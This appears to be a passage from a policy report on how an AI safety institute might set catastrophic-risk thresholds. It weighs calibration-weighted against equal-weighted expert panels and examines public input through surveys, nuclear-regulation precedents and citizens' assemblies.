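| 6 | 0.026 | 1.68 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.000007 | 2.44 | 0 |

Expert 14 got slightly more weight than Expert 3 despite a lower calibration score, because Expert 14 was more informative. Three experts tied on calibration, which is common because the score depends only on the four counts.

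A cut-off of 0.399 gave the highest combined score, but it would have left only Experts 3 and 14, both from the Washington workshop. The researchers chose 0.01 instead so that both workshops would be represented, which kept six experts from Washington and two from London. This only slightly lowered the weighted average's combined score on the seed questions, from 0.491 to 0.480. The result also didn't depend heavily on any one question. When the researchers removed the seed questions one at a time, the weighted average's calibration score stayed between 0.29 and 0.66.

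The researchers also asked the experts how the quantities were related. For example, if far more ice than expected flows into the sea from Greenland, how likely is it that melting there is also far above expectations? The answers mattered most for the worst cases. With 5°C of warming, ice loss had a 5% chance of raising sea level by more than 823 cm by 2300 if the three ice sheets varied independently, and by more than 966 cm with the experts' answers included. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024), a later reanalysis, also found that such links make extreme sea-level rise more likely. An institute that adds up risks from several kinds of AI misuse should ask experts how those risks are related, since one unexpectedly capable model could raise all of them together.

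**The result.** The weighted average gave these contributions to sea-level rise between 2000 and 2100:

| Warming by 2100 | 5% point | Median | 95% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 3 cm | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 7 cm | 51 cm | 178 cm |

After adding other causes of sea-level rise, such as the expansion of warmer water, the researchers put the 95th percentile for the total at 238 cm in the warmer case. They therefore advised planners to consider rises of more than two metres. The median of 111 cm would not have supported that advice, so it was worth scoring the experts on their whole ranges and not just their best guesses.

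**A high calibration score does not rule out misreading a question.** During the second workshop, the researchers realised that "discharge", the flow of ice into the sea, was ambiguous. Some of the ice already sits below sea level, and losing that part does not raise the sea. Four of the 22 experts had included it. One of them had a high calibration score and a large weight, so the researchers had to use a computer model to correct that person's answers for Antarctica. Performance weights make such mistakes more serious because one person's misreading can strongly affect the final estimate. An institute should therefore check how its most heavily weighted experts understood each target question before it publishes a number.

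## Whether calibration weights beat equal weights, and whether they would for AI

Scoring experts takes work and can give two or three people most of the influence, so an institute should do it only if the result is better than a plain average. Researchers have compared the two methods on dozens of panels, and performance weights have usually done better, mainly by giving narrower ranges. But nearly all these comparisons use seed questions, whose answers somebody could look up, unlike the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe.

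### Testing the weights on the questions that set them

*TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) covers 45 expert panels on subjects such as nuclear accidents, volcanoes, gas pipelines and option trading. It compares the combined scores (calibration times information) of the performance-weighted average, the equal-weighted average and the best single expert. Performance weights scored highest on 27 panels. On another 15, they gave all the weight to one expert and so tied with the best expert. The best expert scored highest on two panels and equal weights on one.

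Equal weights usually had slightly worse calibration and much wider ranges than performance weights, but sometimes their calibration was terrible. On a panel about how fast airborne radioactive particles settle, 13 of the 14 true values were above the equal-weighted median. Equal weights scored 0.001 for calibration, while performance weights, which selected one expert, scored 0.52.

This comparison is biased toward performance weights, because Cooke and Goossens scored them on the same questions they had used to set them. If a hundred people each guess ten coin tosses, the best of them will probably get at least nine right, but has no better chance than anyone else on the next ten. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, therefore asked how the weights perform on questions not used to set them.

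### Testing them on new questions

The answers to the target questions rarely become known, so researchers set the weights with some of the seed questions and score the weighted judgments on the others.

Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and scored the forecast for the removed question. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) objected that this test is unfair because removing a question shifts weight towards the people who answered it badly.

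Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, illustrate the objection with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, they have done equally well, so they get equal weight and their average is 50%. If one tail is left out, the first expert looks four times as good. The weighted average for heads is then 4/5 × 80% + 1/5 × 20% = 68%, which leaves only 32% for the missing tail. Leaving out a head likewise gives the missing head 32%. Over all ten tosses, these weighted forecasts make the actual results about a hundred times less likely than equal weights do. The bias is real, but the example also shows how unstable such weights can be, since leaving out one toss changed them from one-to-one to four-to-one.

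Cooke preferred to split the seed questions in half, set the weights on one half, score them on the other, and then swap. In 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions, performance weights beat equal weights in 20 of the 26 comparisons. If the methods were equally good, 20 or more wins would happen about 0.5% of the time. (Cooke gave 0.12%, which is the chance of 21 or more.) Two of the 20 wins mean little, because they came from a panel on radioactive material in soil where both methods had calibration scores of 0.001 or less.

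Justin Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) tried every possible split of the seed questions in 62 studies. Colson and Cooke applied Eggstaff's code to 33 newer studies and focused on splits that use 80% of the seed questions to set the weights. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended this test to 49 studies. In the table, the ratio is the performance-weighted combined score divided by the equal-weighted one, averaged over the studies.

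| Test | Performance weights did better | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen, one question removed at a time | 9 of 14 | |
| Cooke, halves | 20 of 26 | |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, all splits | 45 of 62 | 2.25 |
| Colson and Cooke, all splits | 23 of 33 | 1.32 |
| Colson and Cooke, 80% splits | 26 of 33 | 1.44 |
| Cooke and colleagues, 80% splits | 42 of 49 | 1.63 |

The rows overlap because the 49 studies include the 33. After removing duplicates from the two sets of all-split results, Colson and Cooke count 54 wins in 73 studies, or 74%, which is very unlikely to be due to luck.

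Most of the favourable results come from Cooke and his co-authors, though their data are public. Outside researchers have found less of an advantage. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng, who also removed one question at a time, found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke point out that some of Lin and Cheng's figures don't match the standard software.

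### How large the gain is

In Colson and Cooke's 80% splits, the performance-weighted average was about twice as informative as the equal-weighted one, which corresponds to a range roughly half as wide, but its calibration score was about three-quarters as high. The ratio of 1.44 therefore does not mean that the estimates are 44% closer to the truth. In the larger set of 49 studies, the mean calibration scores were 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights, and a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. An institute that uses performance weights should expect much narrower ranges that are slightly less reliable.

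Narrower ranges help only if they still contain the truth, and these tests check this poorly. With ten seed questions, using 80% of them to set the weights leaves two for the test. If a method's 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time, they would still contain both answers in 49% of such tests, compared with 81% for ranges that contain the truth 90% of the time.

Colson and Cooke reply that small tests weaken the calibration score equally for both methods. But small tests still favour the method with narrower ranges, because it gets full credit for being informative while its misses are unlikely to show up. When they kept 60–80% of the questions for the test, performance weights did better in only 19 or 20 of the 33 studies, which is consistent with chance. They attribute this to having too few remaining questions to identify the good experts. That and the advantage small tests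 give to narrow ranges are probably both part of the explanation.

The gain also varies widely between panels. In the 80% splits, the ratio was 7.5 for a panel on errors by flight crews but only 0.44 for one on surgical procedures. For the Great Lakes panel on invasive species, performance weights scored about sixteen times as high as equal weights on the questions used to set them, but only 2% higher on held-back questions. Part of that drop comes from the smaller test, but the drop is still a good reason to take Clemen's objection seriously.

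Performance weights help most when the panel's best expert is well calibrated. In Colson and Cooke's studies, the average ratio was 1.54 when the best expert had a calibration score above 0.05, and 1.14 otherwise. The number of experts and the number of seed questions made no detectable difference.

All the 80% splits used the cut-off that gave the weighted average its highest score. Choosing the cut-off this way makes the weights unstable. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for the 2018 ice-sheet panel using 13 of its 16 seed questions, in all 560 possible combinations. Eight experts got some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out. A fixed cut-off such as 0.05 should be steadier, but these tests don't measure how well one performs.

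#### Accuracy of the best guess

Some users want only a single number. The working paper *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) compared several ways of getting one, and some of the figures changed in the published version of 2020. Both versions used the plain average of the experts' medians as the benchmark. The table shows how much larger the benchmark's typical error was than each alternative's.

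| Best guess | Working paper | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Performance-weighted average of the experts' medians | 43% | not given |
| Median of the equal-weighted distribution | 29% | 46% |
| Median of the performance-weighted distribution | 58% | 65% |

The figures of 43% and 29% do not isolate the gains from performance weights and equal weights, because the two methods also differ in what they average. One averages the experts' medians, and the other averages their whole distributions. The 65% figure means that the benchmark's error is 1.65 times as large, so switching away from the benchmark reduces the error by 39%, not by 65% as the published paper says in one place.

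The last two rows of the table differ mainly in the weights. Performance weights reduced the typical error from 1.65 to 1.46, or about 12%. With them, 94 of 569 forecasts were within 10% of the true value, compared with 81 for equal weights. Even this small advantage may be overstated, because the researchers used the same questions to set the weights and to measure the errors. On questions not used to set the weights, Eggstaff's team found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth 74% of the time, but the size of the improvement also matters.

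Most of the improvement over the benchmark thus comes from averaging whole distributions, which requires no seed questions. In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of their medians was 533, presumably because some very high guesses pulled it up, while the medians of both pooled distributions were close to 200. The researchers did not try taking the median of the experts' medians, which is the simplest fix and might have achieved much of the same gain.

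### The sceptics

The psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits, because expertise is so hard to measure reliably. Cooke objected in a reply, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), that they had not used the extensive public data on how experts perform. Bolger and Rowe responded in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experiments could settle the matter.

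The 74% success rate is too high to dismiss, but researchers mostly can't use Cooke's archive to test whether the advantage holds on questions unlike those used to set the weights. In the archive, they use some seed questions to predict performance on other seed questions, and the same analysts chose both. An experimenter could make the test questions gradually less similar and find out when the advantage disappears.

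An example that Cooke devised for a different purpose gives some support to Bolger and Rowe's doubt about measuring expertise. Two forecasters give the chance of rain on 1,000 days. Each uses ten probabilities, from 5% to 95%, on 100 days apiece. When the first forecaster says 5%, it rains 5% of the time, when they say 15%, it rains 15% of the time, and so on. The second forecaster gives less than 50% on every dry day and more than 50% on every rainy day.

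The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated and the second is badly calibrated, but a scoring rule that rewards probabilities close to each day's outcome gives the first 0.665 and the second 0.835. Cooke rightly concludes that such rules are unsuitable for finding well-calibrated experts. But a farmer deciding when to harvest would much rather hire the second forecaster, whose probabilities are always on the correct side of 50%. Weighting experts by calibration can therefore give too little weight to the person who knows the most about the subject.

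In 2018 the statistician Robert Winkler and colleagues raised another doubt, that the measured differences between experts may be noise. An expert might score badly because they were tired or because the seed questions happened not to suit them. To test this, Cooke and colleagues created 1,000 scrambled versions of each of the 49 panels by randomly redistributing the answers to each question among the experts. The real panel's average calibration score was higher than those of 95% of its scrambled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas noise alone would produce that result in about two or three.

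So experts do differ, but equal weights could still be as good as performance weights, contrary to what Cooke and colleagues infer. Ten questions may be too few to measure the differences well, and badly estimated weights can do worse than equal ones even when some experts are better than others. Economists who combine forecasts have often found that a simple average beats more elaborate weights for this reason.

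#### Whether the effort pays

In *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) applied the classical model to the earlier forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. The typical group's calibration score was 0.36 both with equal weights and with most versions of performance weights. Its information score rose from 1.14 with equal weights to about 1.6 with the best-scoring cut-offs. But in some groups those cut-offs made the best guesses less accurate than the median individual's. The team also tested the weights on the same questions it had used to set them.

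Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weights can help but are not guaranteed to, and that decision-makers must judge whether they are worth the effort. Finding seed questions was difficult even for the Great Barrier Reef, which scientists monitor closely, because few results would arrive within three to six months. Cooke and Goossens estimated that a full expert study takes one to three months of a person's time, and thought that skipping the seed questions would save only some of that time. Seed questions should take less work for AI, because unpublished test results are plentiful.

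### What forecasting tournaments add

Forecasting tournaments provide separate evidence for using people's track records. The Good Judgment Project won a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, after selecting a small group of superforecasters from more than 3,000 people. Colson and Cooke point out that this amounts to giving 98% of the participants no weight.

Forecasting tournaments are only loosely comparable to a panel. Tournament organisers can choose from thousands of people who have answered many questions about current events, while an institute may have twenty specialists and ten or fifteen seed questions. With so little evidence, picking a single best specialist is risky.

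In *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014) proposed ranking people by their recent accuracy and averaging the judgments of the top five or so, as a compromise between using the whole crowd and using the single best judge. In simulations and 90 existing data sets, these small groups were accurate in a wide range of conditions, while the whole crowd and the single best judge each did poorly in some. An institute should avoid weights that give fewer than about five people substantial influence. If the ranking is partly luck, averaging five people's judgments will still cancel out some of their errors.

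### From seed questions to catastrophic AI risk

Weights are useful only if the people who do well on seed questions also do well on the target questions. Researchers could check this in a Dutch study of property investment, where the seed questions were about office-rent indices for large cities and the targets were the rents of particular buildings a year later. When Cooke split this study's questions, one half seems to have contained the indices and the other the rents. Weights from the indices gave a combined score of 0.235 on the rents, compared with 0.030 for equal weights. This is encouraging, but rents and rent indices are very similar.

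A panel on space debris went less well. Its seed questions were about how many pieces of tracked debris entered orbit each year from 1961 to 1986, while the institute that commissioned the study wanted to know about the next ten years. The experts did not know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the real numbers rose and fell almost at random. Cooke and Goossens concluded that the seed questions were a poor choice because the experts had no relevant knowledge to apply to them.

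Setting AI thresholds may be more like a third case, a study of Dutch flood defences. Experts answered seed questions about water levels around 2 metres above the baseline. The target questions were about the same quantity under more extreme conditions than any seed question covered, with levels above 3.5 metres. An institute can score its panel on current models and ordinary cyberattacks, but it wants judgments about stronger models and disasters that have never happened. Hemming and colleagues list how much seed questions can differ from the targets as an open problem.

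#### Why outcomes can't settle it

For most questions, an institute could wait and see whether its highest-weighted experts were right, but for a rare catastrophe it would have to wait centuries.

Suppose Expert A puts the yearly chance of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and Expert B puts it at 1.5%. These are the median answers that biosecurity specialists gave in 2025 before and after assuming that AI had matched a top team of virologists. A year without an epidemic is 1.012 times as likely if A is right (0.997/0.985). Ten such years favour A by only 1.13 to 1, whereas a single year with an epidemic favours B by 5 to 1.

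Now suppose B is right. Evidence from separate years multiplies, so it is easier to add up the logarithms. The average evidence for B from one year is

0.015 × ln(0.015/0.003) + 0.985 × ln(0.985/0.997) = 0.0122

Evidence of 20 to 1 corresponds to ln 20, or about 3.0, and dividing that by 0.0122 gives about 245 years, with three or four epidemics on average. If A is right, reaching 20 to 1 in A's favour would take about 414 years. Both figures assume that the years are independent and the risk stays the same, but AI companies release new models every few months.

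#### What irrelevant weights would cost

The best indirect evidence, from the 2022 forecasting tournament, is discouraging for calibration weights. People's accuracy on short-run questions was almost unrelated to their views on long-run risk. Giving accurate forecasters more weight would therefore not consistently raise or lower the estimate, and it would make the estimate depend on fewer people. Accurate forecasters may still know more about catastrophes than others do.

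Unequal weights can reduce accuracy if they are irrelevant to the target question, and the ice-sheet panel's weights can be used to estimate by how much. Suppose its 20 experts were equally good at the target question and their errors were independent. The squared error of the weighted average would then be proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 0.05 for equal weights and 0.20 for the actual weights, which ranged from 30% down to zero. The typical error would therefore be twice as large as with equal weights, the same as if the panel had five equally weighted members.

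Unequal weights lose less accuracy when experts make similar mistakes, because a larger panel then adds less. If each pair's errors had a correlation of 0.5, the ice-sheet weights would increase the typical error by only 7% compared with equal weights, while giving one expert all the weight would increase it by 38%. On ordinary questions, performance weights reduced the error of best guesses by about 12%, so moderately unequal weights are reasonable if they are likely to be relevant. Giving one expert all the weight would require very strong evidence for that expert.

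The choice of weights matters more for catastrophic risk than these percentages suggest, because experts disagree so much. On the panel that forecast the laboratory trial with novices, the middle half of the estimates of the probability of a major outbreak in 2028 ranged from 0.005% to 1%. If performance weighting gave all the weight to one expert, the answer could change 200-fold depending on who had best predicted laboratory results.

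### Which estimates should get performance weights

An institute should use performance weights where it can score the panel on many recent questions of the same kind, and equal weights elsewhere.

| Estimate | Weights | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test results of the next models | Performance | New results arrive every few months |
| Success rates in uplift trials | Performance, if the seed questions include laboratory results | Good forecasts of test scores may not carry over to practical work |
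| Steps of an attack that testers can stage, such as getting past a safeguard | Performance | Testers can repeat the step and count successes |
| How many groups will attack, and how often | Equal, until there are enough incident counts to score people | Past attackers may behave differently once they have better AI |
| Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Equal, with the full range of answers | No outcome will arrive in time to check the weights |

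The weights should be separate for each row, since specialists did better on AI test scores and superforecasters on the laboratory trial.

Shared errors are the best reason to use performance weights for near-term capabilities. Most forecasters have underestimated AI test scores, so an equal-weighted average has tended to be too low, much like that of the panel on radioactive particles. If a few members have repeatedly predicted these scores accurately on different kinds of test, the institute should give them more weight.

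The institute should test whether performance weights beat equal weights on held-out seed questions before using them. Colson and Cooke suggest that a study whose weights fail this test might use equal weights instead. A test on one small panel will be too weak to prove much, so the institute should pool results from several panels over time.

It can also test whether weights based on one kind of question improve forecasts on another. Before the next laboratory trial, it could weight the panel by how well each member forecast AI test scores, record the weighted and unweighted forecasts for the trial, and see which was closer to the result. If the weighted forecast was closer in several trials, that would justify using test-score questions to set weights for uplift trials. Repeated failures to beat the unweighted forecast would be a strong reason not to use those weights for catastrophes,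 which resemble test scores even less than uplift trials do.

Giving panelists equal weight on the yearly chance of a catastrophe avoids pretending to know who is right, but it doesn't make the average reliable. If half the panel says 0.005% and half says 1%, the average is about 0.5%, which nobody on the panel believes. The institute should report both groups' answers and reasons alongside the average, so that whoever sets the threshold can see how much depends on which group is right.

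## What affected communities and the public should decide

People exposed to a risk can help set a threshold in two ways. They may know facts that experts have missed, and they have a claim to say how much risk they will bear.

An institute can check people's factual judgments for accuracy and weight them accordingly, as it does with experts. How much risk to bear is a value judgment, so calibration weights don't apply.

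### What the sheep farmers knew

After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. The British government restricted sheep sales and expected to lift the ban within three weeks. Lambs lose about half their caesium every 12 days, so three weeks on clean grass would have cut their levels to about 30% of where they started.

But the grass stayed contaminated because upland soils, which are acidic and rich in organic matter, kept passing caesium back to the plants. Scientists had expected the soil to bind it, as lowland clay does. *Radiocaesium*, from the Macaulay Institute, a Scottish soil research centre, acknowledges that the early predictions were wrong for these soils. The ban became indefinite in July 1986, and the last restrictions ended only in 2012.

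The sociologist Brian Wynne studied the farmers' perspective in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992). The farmers were not experts on caesium, but they knew how hill sheep behave. When scientists planned a field experiment with sheep confined to a plot, the farmers advised against it because penned sheep don't live like sheep on the open hills, but the scientists went ahead. Even Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical review of a book of similar studies, accepts that the scientists were wrong to ignore this advice. The reviewer also complains that local people in such studies often struggled to understand the science, but the farmers could still be right about sheep.

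An institute should ask people about things they deal with every day. For a threshold on cyberattacks, nurses may know how long a ward can run on paper records before it has to turn patients away, while computer security specialists may only be guessing. The institute could ask both groups to predict the result of the hospital's next emergency drill. If the nurses' predictions are more accurate, their judgments should get more weight on that step of the risk model.

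Wynne also found that people's trust in scientific advice depends on their relationship with the institutions that give it. An institution is likely to lose that trust if its confident three-week forecast proves wrong by decades.

### How regulators set limits for nuclear power

#### Britain

Britain's numerical limits grew out of a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station. The inquiry lasted from January 1983 to March 1985, according to Statewatch's *SIZEWELL B PUBLIC INQUIRY*. Sir Frank Layfield, who led it, concluded that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, but that people had too little information to form an opinion. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could discuss them.

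The result was the Health and Safety Executive's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which HSE revised in 1992. It distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People tolerate a risk if they live with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it, and want it reduced further where possible. They accept a risk if they are content to leave it roughly as it is. If a risk is tolerable but not yet acceptable, a company must keep reducing it as far as is reasonably practicable. The table shows the yearly chances of death that HSE chose as the limits.

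| Limit | Yearly chance of death | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Most that is tolerable for a worker | 1 in 1,000 | The most that large groups of workers in any British industry ordinarily accept |
| Most that is tolerable for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Ten times stricter than for workers; about the average risk from traffic |
| Benchmark for the public near new nuclear stations | 1 in 100,000 | Proposed after a later inquiry |
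| Broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 | About the risk of being electrocuted at home |

HSE wrote that these judgments were "not matters for experts alone", but its officials and their expert advisers chose the original numbers, mostly by comparing nuclear power with risks people already ran. The public then had until 6 May 1988 to comment, and 24 organisations and individuals had done so by late July, according to Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament. The commission that oversees HSE then agreed with its expert advisory committee that the proposed risk levels were tolerable, provided that strict regulation continued.

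A second inquiry, into a new station at Hinkley Point, had more visible effects. Michael Barnes, who led it, proposed limiting the public's risk to 1 in 100,000, and HSE adopted this as its benchmark for new stations. He also suggested limiting the average worker's risk to 1 in 5,000. HSE declined to make this a standard because the average depends on whether a company counts temporary staff and people who never work with radiation. An AI developer could likewise lower the average risk per user by counting more users who face little risk.

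In 1988 HSE suggested that one considerable accident per 10,000 years was just tolerable for a whole programme of modern reactors. By 1992 it thought nobody could set such a figure for unknown future designs, so it preferred a limit for each plant. A limit for each plant is easier to enforce, but it lets the total risk grow as plants are added. If each of 50 AI models had a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster, the yearly chance of at least one disaster would be about 1 in 200. A safety institute should therefore ask people how much total risk from all models they would tolerate, and then divide that amount among the models.

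Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still uses the tolerability framework. According to its guidance on accidents, its numerical targets come partly from arguments made at public inquiries.

#### The United States

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on safety goals after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. It held workshops in 1981, invited public comments on a draft in 1982, tried out a revised version from 1983, and adopted the final policy in 1986. Under that policy, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for an average person living within a mile of it, and no more than 0.1% to the cancer deaths from other causes among people living within ten miles.

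An American's chance of dying in an accident was then about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the first goal works out to 1 in 2 million a year. The equivalent figure for cancer is about 1 in 500,000. The trial version had averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles. Averaging over ten miles instead gives more weight to the people who live closest.

Both countries consulted the public about numbers that officials had already drafted. That is better than no consultation, but 24 responses are very weak evidence that a country of over 50 million people finds a risk tolerable. A safety institute should ask people what limits on risk they want before it proposes its own.

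### Methods of finding out how much risk people accept

#### Inferring it from what people do

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated acceptable risk from people's behaviour, an approach called revealed preferences. He compared the death rates of activities with their benefits and concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones with similar benefits. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would tolerate about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

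Many thousands of people died early because they had worked with asbestos, often before anyone had told them it was dangerous. The fact that they did this work does not show how much risk they were willing to take. Similarly, using a chatbot does not show that someone accepts the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic.

Economists have nevertheless applied the approach to AI. They can use the extra wages that dangerous jobs offer, for example, to estimate what people would pay to avoid a small risk of death. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses such estimates to calculate that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. That value could justify spending 5% of GDP a year for two decades to reduce the risk, if the spending works. In most of the cases Jones modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year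 was worthwhile even without counting future generations.

Government budgets suggest a much lower figure. The US spends far less on asteroid defence than the same values would justify, although most Americans support the work. Revealed preferences therefore depend heavily on which behaviour the analyst examines.

#### Asking people

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly about risks in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), a method called stated preferences. The 76 participants, members of a civic organisation in Oregon and their spouses, rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from vaccination to nuclear power. They thought many of the risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society has already found an acceptable balance by trial and error.

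*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports on a survey that asked 933 Australians about specific AI trade-offs. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

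Answers like these can help an institute compare the harm of a miss with the harm of a false alarm. If each year of delay is equally bad, someone who would wait ten years to remove 4.5 percentage points of risk should be willing to wait one year to remove 0.45 points. Someone who would wait 50 years for the same reduction should be willing to wait a year to remove only 0.09 points. Suppose delaying a model for a year would cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 points. A panel using the second person's answer would delay it, but a panel using the first person's answer would do so only if people would in fact accept a year's delay for a smaller reduction than that answer implies.

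But people may not have thought about the numbers so carefully. Most respondents still supported the delay when it became five times as long, so they may mainly have been expressing a general preference for caution. An institute should vary both the delay and the reduction in risk between respondents. If support hardly changes, the answers are not precise enough to set a limit.

The same survey found that 94% of Australians expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, but this standard could refer to the risk per use or to the number of deaths per year. Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. If people used AI a billion times a day and each use were as risky as a flight, about 12,000 people would die each year, roughly 80 times as many as in aviation, even though AI would meet the standard per use.

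The alternatives on offer also matter. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) asked 1,007 likely US voters to choose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI:

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

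A campaigner could truthfully report that 63% of voters prefer a ban or that only 21% do, depending on which question they cite. Together, the answers give a clear order, with standards first and no regulation last, which a single question would not have shown. Similarly, Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, found that wording changed the figures in five US surveys but never the overall result. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, while 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned.

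Most polls measure only this general attitude. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In a poll covered by The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents warned of at least a moderate risk. An institute can't tell from either result whether a risk of 1 in 1,000 would be low enough.

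Attitudes also change. The Lowy Institute found that 64% of Australians think the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, 12 points more than in 2024. An institute should therefore repeat its survey at least every two years.

#### Bringing people together

In a citizens' assembly, randomly selected people hear evidence and make recommendations, as in Renn's citizen panels. They have time to understand what a one-in-a-million risk means and to hear from others who have more to lose.

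The assembly's members cannot make anyone follow their advice. In 2019 President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate "without filter". After nine months of work, its 150 members made 149 proposals. Macron rejected three immediately, and the government later weakened or dropped many others. Before the assembly meets, an institute should therefore get a written commitment from whoever sets the threshold to either adopt the assembly's limit or explain publicly why not.

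Stakeholder panels consist of representatives of organised groups, such as companies, unions and environmental organisations. AI policy experts prefer these panels to any other way of setting thresholds. The panels can work faster than an assembly because their members already know the subject, but they depend on the important groups agreeing to take part.

A group that expects to lose in a consensus process, or thinks the organisers have already decided, may do better by staying out and campaigning. In 1990, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced that it might exempt some very low radiation doses from regulation. After an outcry, it tried to reach a consensus with industry, states and environmental groups, but major environmental groups refused to join and the attempt collapsed. Congress revoked the policy in 1992.

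To set a limit on tolerable risk, an institute should first run a survey to find out how widely views differ, then ask an assembly to choose the limit. Stakeholders can give evidence to the assembly, as developers do to the expert panel. Revealed preferences are best used to check the assembly's choice. If the assembly chooses a limit a thousand times looser than the one people apply to other involuntary risks, the institute should ask the assembly's members why.

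### The case for a global citizens' assembly

Several people want to extend this approach to the whole world. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Tang note that several AI companies' leaders say they want to slow down but can't do so alone. Governments face the same problem, since the US and China each fear that the other will keep going. Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Nobody prefers the hare, so each hunter will stay if confident that the others will.

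Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each government, racing is worth 4 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A government should then slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to do the same. Independent evaluators could make each government more confident that the other will slow down by reporting what each company is doing. But Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators can't reassure a rival government if the companies engage them and they apply the companies' own thresholds. They want a witness that everyone finds credible.

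The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing ahead of a rival that has slowed down were worth 12 instead of 4, each government would do better to race whatever it expected the other to do, and no reassurance from an assembly would change that. Whether governments see the contest this way is a factual question that the comparison doesn't settle.

An assembly would also be poorly suited to giving evidence about AI systems, because its members could not inspect them. It would be much better at choosing the risk threshold that the evaluators apply. A threshold chosen by people from every region would at least not look like one country's attempt to hold back another.

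Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are well suited to saying how much risk a society will bear, but not to diagnosing technical incidents, which requires specialists and details that could be dangerous to share. This answers most of the objection that citizens lack technical knowledge. They can decide whether a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an epidemic is too high without understanding how a model could help someone make a virus.

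An assembly can't react to a new model within days. Xiyue suggests that it set limits on emergency action in advance so that officials can act quickly. The assembly would later review whether they stayed within those limits. A tolerable level of risk chosen in advance can also be used for several models.

A global assembly would take longer to organise. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an August 2026 essay, Landemore concedes that there may not be time. She proposes starting with a worldwide consultation through AI chatbots, which could produce a draft within months. Online discussions between people would follow, then local and national assemblies, and finally a global one that could overrule the earlier results.

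Starting public consultation with chatbots would let AI companies control how the public hears the question. Landemore acknowledges this and cites a comparison of 25 AI models in which many expressed more extreme values than the average person surveyed in 88 countries. Chatbots are tolerable for a first draft of broad principles, but they are a poor way to ask people how much risk they will accept from the companies that make them.

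*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which favours government by randomly selected citizens, argues that random selection protects an assembly against capture. Random selection does make members hard to bribe or lobby beforehand, but whoever picks the speakers and writes the briefing can still influence the result.

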